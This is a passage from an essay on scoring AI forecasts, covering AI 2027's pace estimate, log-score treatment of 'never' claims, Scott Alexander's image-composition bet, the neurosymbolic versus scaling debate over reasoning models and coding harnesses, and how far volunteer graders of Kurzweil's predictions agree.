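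Overall, the group put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The assessment covered progress only through the end of 2025, so it excluded the models released early the next year.

The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. It averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it thinks the real uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but readers would have more reason to trust the weights if the group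 had announced them along with the predictions.

A pace can be turned into a new date by stretching the time since publication. If the scenario puts an event at date S, and p is the pace, the event should arrive at

2025.25 + (S − 2025.25)/p

The scenario has AI automating coding at about the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year.

| Averaging method | Pace | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
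|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average moves the first date by almost a year and the second by about 18 months. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. When it allowed for that, its 65% estimate moved to a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

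This arithmetic assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole story. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap after that. Evidence that the ordinary part is roughly on schedule doesn't show that the leap will follow. I think this is the most serious limit on the method. The group partly concedes it, and expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to predict with confidence whether the leap will begin in 2027.

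### Which line was the forecast?

The result for time horizons depends on what counts as the forecast. The group had published a graph of how METR's 80% time horizon would grow, but the curve contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which AI reaches superhuman coding in March 2027.

Both figures are useful. The 1.04 tests the model, and the 0.66 tests what the group told its readers, who had no way of knowing that the graph was wrong. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for scoring public claims.

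The problem could recur with the forecasts for the end of 2026. The group says that the old model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory of the same overall speed in its newer model reaches about a year. One reader asked which of these was the prediction. If a working year is about 2,000 hours, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 17, or four doublings. The group needs to choose one before the results arrive.

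The writers also may not deserve to lose marks if 2027 is the wrong year. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median was later by publication, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The pace multiplier therefore scores only the scenario. Scoring the writers' forecasts would require applying the CRPS to the distributions they held at the time.

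### The dispute over uplift

The lowest figure, 17%, was for AI software R&D uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's own AI software research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mostly reflected things less directly related to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading. After publishing the scenario, the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift was at the start, partly because a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The line had moved down, but its slope was about what they had expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure was an educated guess. (He also described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 0.83. That looks like a slip, because he had just explained why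 the number was so low.)

For example, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 during 2025, and the group now believes it rose from 1.05 to 1.35 (these numbers are invented). The gain was 0.3 in both cases, so the pace is 1 when measured from the corrected start. Measured from the original start of 1.3, the gain was only 0.05, so the pace is 0.17.

The two descriptions imply very different dates for coding automation. If progress continues at 0.17 of the scenario's pace, automation arrives in 2035. But if uplift at the end of 2025 was about where the group had thought it was in April, the scenario is running up to nine months late, and automation arrives by about autumn 2027. A grader who finds that a forecast started from the wrong level should report a delay, not a pace. Kokotajlo's reply is right about this, although the forecast was still wrong about the level.

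Second Thoughts had quoted 80% for revenue, but Lifland explained in a reply that this was an average of revenue and valuation. By then, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuation was about on trend.

### Grading the story's words

The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice, which the group rated broadly accurate. The group had expected rivals to be three to nine months behind the leading company, but found that the gap was more like zero to two months. It also admitted that its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was an easy prediction, because it was already true when the scenario was published.

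In comments to the AI Futures Project, readers objected to some of the wording. One asked how the group could grade a claim about the leading company's advantage without naming the company. The same reader had taken a line about companies "frequently" updating their models to mean daily or weekly retraining, and would have given it a B or B minus. The group replied that the scenario doesn't introduce such constant learning until early 2027. Another reader said the group had overstated the evidence on biological weapons. Anthropic had adopted stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, the reader said, which is a weaker claim than finding that the danger exists.

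These complaints are about readings, and a pace multiplier can't settle them. A grader would need the weighted readings described earlier.

### The updates of 2026

In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than his group expected. He moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group noted that a pace of 65% would also put this milestone in 2028.

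In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

Part of that change could come from the choice of predictions. The group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, which included the very poor result on SWE-bench, and its late-2025 forecasts of computing power, many of which had been on pace. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. The jump from 65% to 70–90% therefore isn't a clean measure of faster progress, though there are good reasons to stop grading old predictions eventually. The group could show how much progress sped up by calculating both figures from only the predictions graded both times.

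The worst result in August was for public salience, meaning how much attention people pay to AI, where the group's chosen survey showed no progress. The group said AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. A commenter trusted the survey more than the group's impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The group accepted that outsiders should prefer the chosen measure if they know nothing else.

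A second argument was that public attention shouldn't affect the pace at all, since it doesn't make AI improve faster. The commenter agreed and suggested grading public attention separately. That seems right, because it is part of the scenario and should count towards the scenario's record, but it is weak evidence of when AI will automate coding.

The August review also marked a prediction for mid-2026 as a miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognizes the importance of AI, merges the country's main AI projects and gives priority to acquiring chips. The AI Futures Project thought it would have heard if that had happened. A pace multiplier helps little here, because no measurement shows whether the government is halfway to such a decision or was never going to make it.

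### How to score "never"

A claim that AI will never do something is still a prediction. Armstrong and colleagues compare such claims to the law of conservation of energy, which implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail. One working machine would refute the law, but no number of failures can prove it.

A prediction that AI will "never" do something needs resolution criteria as much as any other forecast, because even an apparent refutation can be unclear. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a burst of news about AI proving theorems, the writer decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous.

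Once the event is clear, a grader can treat "never" as a very low chance of it happening each year. If that chance comes at a constant rate r per year, the probability that nothing has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the probability density for the event at time t is re^(−rt). The log scores, where higher is better, are

−rt if the event has not happened after t years

ln r − rt if it happens at time t

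Suppose a critic says that AI will never pass some test, and readers take this to mean a rate of 0.01 per year, or about a 1% chance each year. A booster expects AI to pass the test soon, and readers take this to mean a rate of 0.5 per year, which gives about a 39% chance in any one year and an average wait of two years.

| Years | Critic, no event yet | Booster, no event yet | Critic, event now | Booster, event now |
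|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.50 | −4.62 | −1.19 |
| 4 | −0.04 | −2.00 | −4.65 | −2.69 |
| 8 | −0.08 | −4.00 | −4.69 | −4.69 |
| 12 | −0.12 | −6.00 | −4.73 | −6.69 |

If the event comes after four years, the critic scores about −4.6 and the booster about −2.7, so the booster does better despite being too early. The critic gains 0.49 on the booster for every year without the event, and the booster gains ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 when it happens. The critic therefore scores higher only if the event takes longer than about eight years (3.9/0.49).

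This gives the critic credit for being right year after year, which a final verdict of "refuted" would not. It also makes the booster pay for each year of delay. (Measuring time in months would change all the scores for an event by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the comparison.)

The CRPS works less well for "never", because the critic's distribution extends so far into the future that the grader has to set a time limit, which the log score doesn't need. If the event happens four years after the prediction, the critic's CRPS is about 5.2 with a ten-year limit and 27.8 with a fifty-year limit. The booster's is about 1.5 in both cases.

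### Putting numbers in the speaker's mouth

A grader who converts her "never" to a small positive rate, such as 1% a year, is usually being lenient, though a critic could object that she didn't say that. Taken literally, "never" means a rate of 0, which gives her a perfect log score of 0 for as long as the event doesn't happen and minus infinity if it does. Few people who say "never" about a technology would accept being scored that way.

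The number might still misrepresent an argument from principle. A critic may think that the event is impossible for a reason, and that the passing of another year makes no difference. The grader can handle this by separating her confidence in the argument from the yearly chance if the argument is wrong. Suppose she is 90% sure of it, and would otherwise expect a rate of 0.1 a year. The probability of no event after t years is

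0.9 + 0.1e^(−0.1t)

She starts with the same chance of about 1% a year, but it falls over time because each uneventful year is a little more evidence that she is right. If the event comes after four years, she scores −5.0 instead of −4.6 because she made a stronger claim.

Armstrong and colleagues defend the related practice of drawing a testable claim from a philosophical argument, even if its author might reject that claim. The philosopher John Lucas argued that machines can't match human minds because a formal system can't recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. He set no limit on how well a machine might perform, so his conclusion is hard to test. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a weaker version, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI.

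They warn against reinterpreting a claim to help or harm an argument. Opponents tend to broaden a claim until it is easy to refute, and supporters tend to narrow it until it is safe. The narrower version may also have little content. For example, Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows for a machine that beats people in every situation they will ever meet, so the result is a weaker case against AI than it sounds.

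Ideally, the grader should ask the critic for her own rate. If she won't give one, the grader can try several and see whether the ranking changes. A critic at 5% a year beats the same booster only if the event takes at least about 5 years. At 1% it has to take about 8 years, and at 0.1% about 12. If the event takes four years, the booster wins at all three rates, so nobody needs to agree on what "never" meant.

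The booster's number needs the same check. If he had said that the event was almost certain within a year, a fair rate might be 2 per year, which gives an 86% chance in the first year. He would then score −7.3 if the event happened after four years, which is lower than all three critics.

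## How can a right explanation be credited apart from a wrong forecast?

A forecaster can be right about why something will happen and wrong about when, or right about the event for a bad reason. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a grader needs to score four parts of the claim separately: the outcome, the date, the mechanism (the speaker's account of why systems will succeed or fail), and the auxiliary assumptions (whatever else has to be true for the mechanism to produce that outcome by that date).

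In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a forecast that has all four parts. He had noticed that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 drew most of the objects he asked for but combined them wrongly, so lipstick meant for a fox might end up on an astronaut. In *My Bet*, Alexander guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL·E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and solved all of these problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed, arguing that the errors came from the lack of an internal world model and that truly fixing them "seems AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI.

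### The bet between Alexander and Vitor

They bet $100 on how well the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would handle five prompts, with ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The prompts asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder; an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail; an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick; and pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. If the two disagreed about the pictures, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

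Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory. Google's Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, showed the pictures to ten raters, who clearly accepted only the cat. They split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, but he had already written that Imagen's success made him more certain that scale and normal progress can sometimes solve very difficult problems. He had therefore used a generous grade for the outcome as evidence for the mechanism. In a blind comparison run by Surge AI, 20 raters preferred Imagen on three of the prompts and DALL·E 2 on the other two.

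The company tried again in January 2024 and reported the result in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. In late 2024 a forum post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's newer model four out of five. Alexander scored a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that December more strictly. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he reported that GPT-4o then got all five right on 1 June 2025. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

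| Tested | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander) or 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (the forum post) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast did much worse.

| Part | In the essay | Grade | In the bet | Grade |
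|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Size alone fixes the errors | Unscored | None stated | None |
| Auxiliary assumption | DALL·E 3 differs from DALL·E 2 mainly in size | 0 | The five prompts are a fair sample of composition | Disputed |
| Outcome | DALL·E 3 solves all of these problems | 0 | Some model gets three prompts right | 1 |
| Date | Within a year or two | 0 | By 1 June 2025 | 1 |

The essay's auxiliary assumption fails because OpenAI changed more than the model's size. Its researchers credited much of DALL·E 3's improvement in following prompts to training on more detailed captions. The terms of the bet don't mention size, so winning it couldn't show whether size caused the improvement.

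### Right and wrong reasons

The same bet illustrates each combination of a right or wrong explanation with a right or wrong forecast. Suppose Alexander's explanation is the weaker claim that ordinary progress in image models would be enough, and Vitor's is that pictures like these require human-level AI. GPT-4o passed without being human-level AI, so Vitor's explanation was wrong, at least for these five prompts. Four forecasters could have held the following views.

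| Explanation | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress is enough (right) | Expected a pass by June 2025 | Expected a pass in 2023 |
| It takes human-level AI (wrong) | Expected no pass in 2023 | Expected no pass by June 2025 |

Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave about a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen of Surge AI in 2023, but none did. A grader who looked only at outcomes in January 2024 would have ranked people with the worse explanation above people with the better one. Eighteen months later, the same grader would have reversed the ranking, although nobody's explanation had changed.

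### Which part of the theory did the work?

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories that were partly false but predicted well. Nineteenth-century physicists made excellent predictions about light while believing that it travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher distinguished the working posits of a theory, which scientists use to derive its successful predictions, from things they merely suppose must exist. The mathematics of light waves was a working posit and the ether was not, so the successful predictions support only the mathematics.

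Stathis Psillos offered a stricter test in *Scientific Realism* (1999). A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction if the prediction does not follow without the hypothesis and no other reasonable hypothesis could replace it.

Alexander's claim about size fails this test. He argued mainly from a track record. Marcus had published simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, such as counting trophies on a table, and a later version of GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of the nine that Alexander tried. Marcus then published failures of GPT-3 itself, and the later version scored 4.5 out of 6 on those. Alexander concluded that the next models would probably fix the errors in pictures too. That conclusion follows whether the next models improve because they are bigger, have better data or use a new design, so his argument did not depend on size.

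Those language tests were better evidence about the mechanism than the bet was. Alexander had also tried similar questions, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples to the training data. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but by 2022 OpenAI was also training it on human feedback to follow instructions, so size wasn't the only difference between the models.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford objects that people usually decide in hindsight which parts of an old theory made it succeed, by checking which parts they still believe. The theory then looks right about everything that mattered. Graders can make the same mistake with pundits, so they should identify the steps an argument needed before checking which were true, just as they should set the weights for different readings of a prediction in advance.

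### Evidence that separates two explanations

A successful prediction supports a mechanism only if success was less likely under the rival explanation. If E is the evidence, M the mechanism and R its rival, the support in bits is

log₂(P(E given M) / P(E given R))

Suppose a model with a general ability to combine objects would win the bet 90% of the time, and a model trained on the bet's prompts would win 70% of the time. A win then provides only 0.36 bits of support for the general ability, enough to move a grader's confidence in it from 50% to 56%. If the general model had an 80% chance of passing a set of new prompts and the trained model had a 20% chance, a pass would provide 2 bits and move the grader from 50% to 80%.

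This is close to Marcus's complaint in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won, but pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. But he reported that it was much better than DALL·E 2, and that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Memorised prompts can't easily explain that success. The mixed results suggest that GPT-4o had a real but limited ability to combine objects.

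They still don't show that size produced it, because the design had changed along with everything else. OpenAI describes DALL·E as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture, and GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, which means it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

A direct test would compare models that differ only in size. Google came close in 2022 with Parti, an image generator that it trained in four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. The largest followed complicated prompts best, which is good evidence that size helps. But Parti passed only two of Alexander's prompts when he tried it that year, so size hadn't been enough by then.

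### Rescuing a theory

People who hold a theory can usually blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists are often right to do this. He described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that scientists are willing to change. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist.

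Lakatos calls a change to a theory progressive if the revised theory makes new predictions and some of them come true. A research programme degenerates if its supporters only change it to accommodate results they already have. A grader can enter the revised theory as a new claim, just as they would a forecast with a revised date.

Alexander's revised theory should be recorded separately from his 2022 prediction. GPT-4o failed when he asked for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He thought models would overcome the problem once they could plan a picture in stages, a skill that developers might add by hand or that might emerge from scaling. In 2022 he had expected a bigger but otherwise similar model. The revised theory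 allows for almost any kind of improvement, so it needs a more specific prediction before it can earn credit.

Marcus's new prediction is that people will still easily find failures of composition at the end of 2027 "because of limitations inherent in LLMs". It has an outcome, a date and a mechanism, but it doesn't specify which systems count as LLMs (large language models). If an image generator passes by writing a plan and checking its work with ordinary software, Marcus could say that it isn't a pure LLM, so he should decide now whether such a system counts. Some harder requests already work. Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, though one good picture doesn't show that failures have become hard to find.

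### Who predicted reasoning models?

Symbolic critics and scaling boosters both claim reasoning models and tool-using agents as successes. Marcus makes the critics' case in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. OpenAI's o3 often solves problems by writing and running Python programs, which are symbolic, and Marcus thinks reasoning models also borrow the older technique of searching several possible solutions. He points to a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 showing diminishing returns from extra computing power on a difficult exam and a dramatic gain from tools.

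In April 2026, Marcus made a stronger claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which he took as proof that Anthropic had turned to classical symbolic AI. He wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Marcus recommended something like this in advance. In 2018 he called deep learning one tool among many and proposed integrating it with symbolic systems, and in 2022 he argued again for hybrids. But in his 2001 book he had called for variables, structured representations and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds, which is more than a network that can call a calculator. He says that adding a code interpreter to a language model falls well short of the integration he thinks AGI will need.

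Marcus's forecasts from just before the first reasoning models show why the columns need separate grades. In July 2024, he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out". If Claude Code is neurosymbolic and the biggest advance since the LLM, he was right about the direction of the technology but wrong about the flame-out.

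The boosters' best evidence comes from how reasoning models learn. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by rewarding correct final answers, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek also tried explicitly searching through possible solutions, but reported that it couldn't get this to work at scale. That counts against the idea that reasoning models succeed because their developers built in symbolic search. Critics can reply that ordinary programs checked R1-Zero's answers during training, so symbols helped produce the model even if it didn't use them afterwards.

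Boosters made different predictions in advance, and a grader should credit each of them only for their own. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that make use of more computation win in the long run, and he named search and learning. Test-time compute fits that claim well. He later told Nature that adding a symbolic, more hand-made element is "probably a mistake", as Scientific American reported. Code interpreters, which people write by hand, fit his view less well. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent deep learning, went further in 2018 and compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022 that the scaling hypothesis was holding up, and his main example was GPT-3, a much larger version of an existing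 model. Someone who meant only that kind of scaling gets little credit for R1-Zero.

Part of the dispute is about the word "symbolic". GPT-2 ran inside an ordinary program that fed it text and chose each word from its probabilities, yet Marcus calls it a pure LLM. If any deterministic code around a network makes the system neurosymbolic, GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too, and the label doesn't explain recent progress. Critics need to say which code matters and what would happen without it. Boosters have the same problem if they count every use of a computer that improves results as "scaling".

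### Longer and altered puzzles

One way to test the mechanism is to make a puzzle longer without changing its rules. Apple researchers did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models solved small versions but collapsed on larger ones, failing with eight discs when they couldn't use code. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus took this as confirmation of an argument he had been making since 1998.

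A much duller explanation also predicts a collapse. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model knows the rule but makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, and any mistake ruins the answer, its chances of success are:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |

The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. Two other findings are more useful to critics. The models reasoned less as puzzle difficulty neared the point of collapse, and giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help much.

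The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that long answers ran into output limits and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses it as an error-ridden joke generated by AI. It did contain mistakes, but the point about unsolvable puzzles is correct whoever wrote it. Another group found that models did much better on problems like Hanoi when they could write code. A model that writes a correct general program has represented the rule in some form, which counts against the claim that it only matches patterns. But the model still needed the program to carry out the rule reliably, as Marcus's narrower claim predicts.

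Changing a puzzle's content tests whether a model relies on memorised methods. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of that drop could be because the new problems were harder, and the models tested are now old. The result is better evidence that those models over-applied familiar methods than that neural networks always will.

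Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University compared a hybrid robot system with two neural models that turn images and instructions into movements. Marcus reports that the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time on a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 34% for the better neural model. On a four-block version that was new to all three systems, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both neural models failed. Critics would predict this result, and few boosters would have done so unprompted. But Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built, so some of its advantage may come from a design that suits this kind of puzzle.

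### Swapping the model and the harness

Marcus's claim about Claude Code is easier to test, because researchers can change the model while keeping the harness (the software around the model), or the reverse. Princeton has done both on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. On Princeton's *Claude Code* page, replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 raises accuracy from 42% to 78%. Opus 4.5 also scores 42% with Princeton's own harness, according to the page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, so switching to Claude Code raises accuracy by the same 36 points. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Claude Code's lead was especially large after the team corrected some grading errors by hand.

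So the harness mattered a great deal on this benchmark, as Marcus would expect, but so did the model. If Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1 because of scale, that counts against his claim that scaling didn't make Claude Code better, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

The harness mattered less in other comparisons. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did about as well with a very simple loop as with Claude Code. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 did no better with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, which came out ahead in 14.5% of samples. METR cautions that its versions of these harnesses were rough and that people normally use them interactively, while its tests ran without human help. The results appeared two months before Marcus's essay, and he would have to explain why 486 branch points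 made no measurable difference in these tests.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness altered a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, but altered the amount of text it processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test of 35 successive versions of another harness with the same model. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no statistically significant upward trend, so adding more hand-written code didn't reliably help.

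All of these harnesses, including METR's simple loop, let the model run programs. Comparing them tests whether elaborate symbolic software beats simple symbolic software, but can't show how a network would do with none. A better experiment would test models of several sizes from one family on fresh puzzles of increasing length, running each model with and without code. The results would favour the boosters if the larger models could handle much longer puzzles without code, and the critics if every size broke down at about the same length until it could run a program.

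## How far do graders agree?

Marcus gave his own seven predictions for 2024 full marks and Habryka gave them 3.25, but both had already taken a side. Better evidence on how much graders differ comes from two assessments organised by Stuart Armstrong, in which volunteers graded the predictions for 2009 and 2019 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

### Two rounds of volunteers

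Armstrong first graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 himself, as he explained in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader who graded the same ten gave Kurzweil a score of only 10–20%. They disagreed about some facts, but the reader thought their grades differed mainly because he required every part of a prediction to be right, while Armstrong graded a prediction "weakly true" if most of it was right.

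Armstrong then split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers, mostly strangers to each other. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them made a total of 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

Armstrong published his instructions to graders in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Graders had to decide what a word such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and they could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. Trivial statements still counted as true. Armstrong also extended the deadline to 2011 because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format.

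A second group graded the same statements through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 of 46 volunteers returned their grades, and 24 of them graded every statement.

| Assessment | Judgments | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 531 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
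| 2009, Youtopia | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The two groups differed by 12 percentage points on the 2009 predictions. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade, but they covered all but one, so their choices probably don't explain much of the gap. They also didn't have the instruction to judge each statement separately, so some of them may have marked a true statement false because it followed a false one.

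The 2019 grades were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (rounded). If these grades earn 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 respectively, Kurzweil's average partial credit is about 0.29. Leaving out the undecided grades lowers it to 0.27, so their treatment makes little difference here.

Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, suggested grading the predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil's dates were ten years too early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. But many of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so Kurzweil's score should rise with time even if neither explanation is right.

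### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two graders give the same verdict, but this can be high by luck. If two people each mark 90% of claims true at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two grades for the same claim, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades, whichever claims they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more than they would if their grades were shuffled.

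Suppose two graders mark ten claims true or false and disagree about two of them.

| List | Both say true | Both say false | Split | Dₒ | Dₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed claims | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Mostly safe claims | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The first list has ten grades of "true" and ten of "false", so the probability that two grades drawn at random differ is 2 × 10 × 10/(20 × 19) = 0.53. In the second list, 18 of the 20 grades are "true", and the probability is only 0.19. The graders agree on 80% of the claims in each list, but in the second they never agree that a claim is false. High agreement on a list of safe predictions is therefore poor evidence that the graders can tell true claims from false ones.

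On a five-point scale, alpha can use the squared gap between grades, so "true" against "false" counts 16 times as much as "true" against "weakly true". Armstrong reported standard deviations instead. They averaged 0.97 per statement for 2019, on a scale where perfect agreement gives 0, an equal number of each grade gives 1.4 and an even split between "true" and "false" gives 2. Comparing 0.97 with the spread of all the grades together implies an alpha of at most about 0.55. (This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the true value is probably closer to 0.5.)

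Lehner and colleagues' raters agreed on 79% of the forecasts they both judged. That implies a similar alpha, about 0.56, if those forecasts came true as often as the rest. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 and treats 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

An alpha of 0.5 means one person's grade is unreliable, but an average of many grades can still be precise. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the typical standard deviation for 2019 is about 0.24, so the standard error of the average is about 0.12 with four graders and 0.08 with nine. Adding graders reduces the effect of their random differences on the average, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

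### Is the claim or the grader at fault?

If people agree about most claims but are divided over one, its wording is the likely cause. The 2019 volunteers disagreed most about the statement that, because computing is everywhere, "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Their grades had a standard deviation of 1.7, close to that of an even split between "true" and "false". Armstrong suggested that people differed over how rare "rarely" is, or over which students would find it a problem. An average grade would not show this disagreement, because an even split and a unanimous "cannot decide" both average 3.

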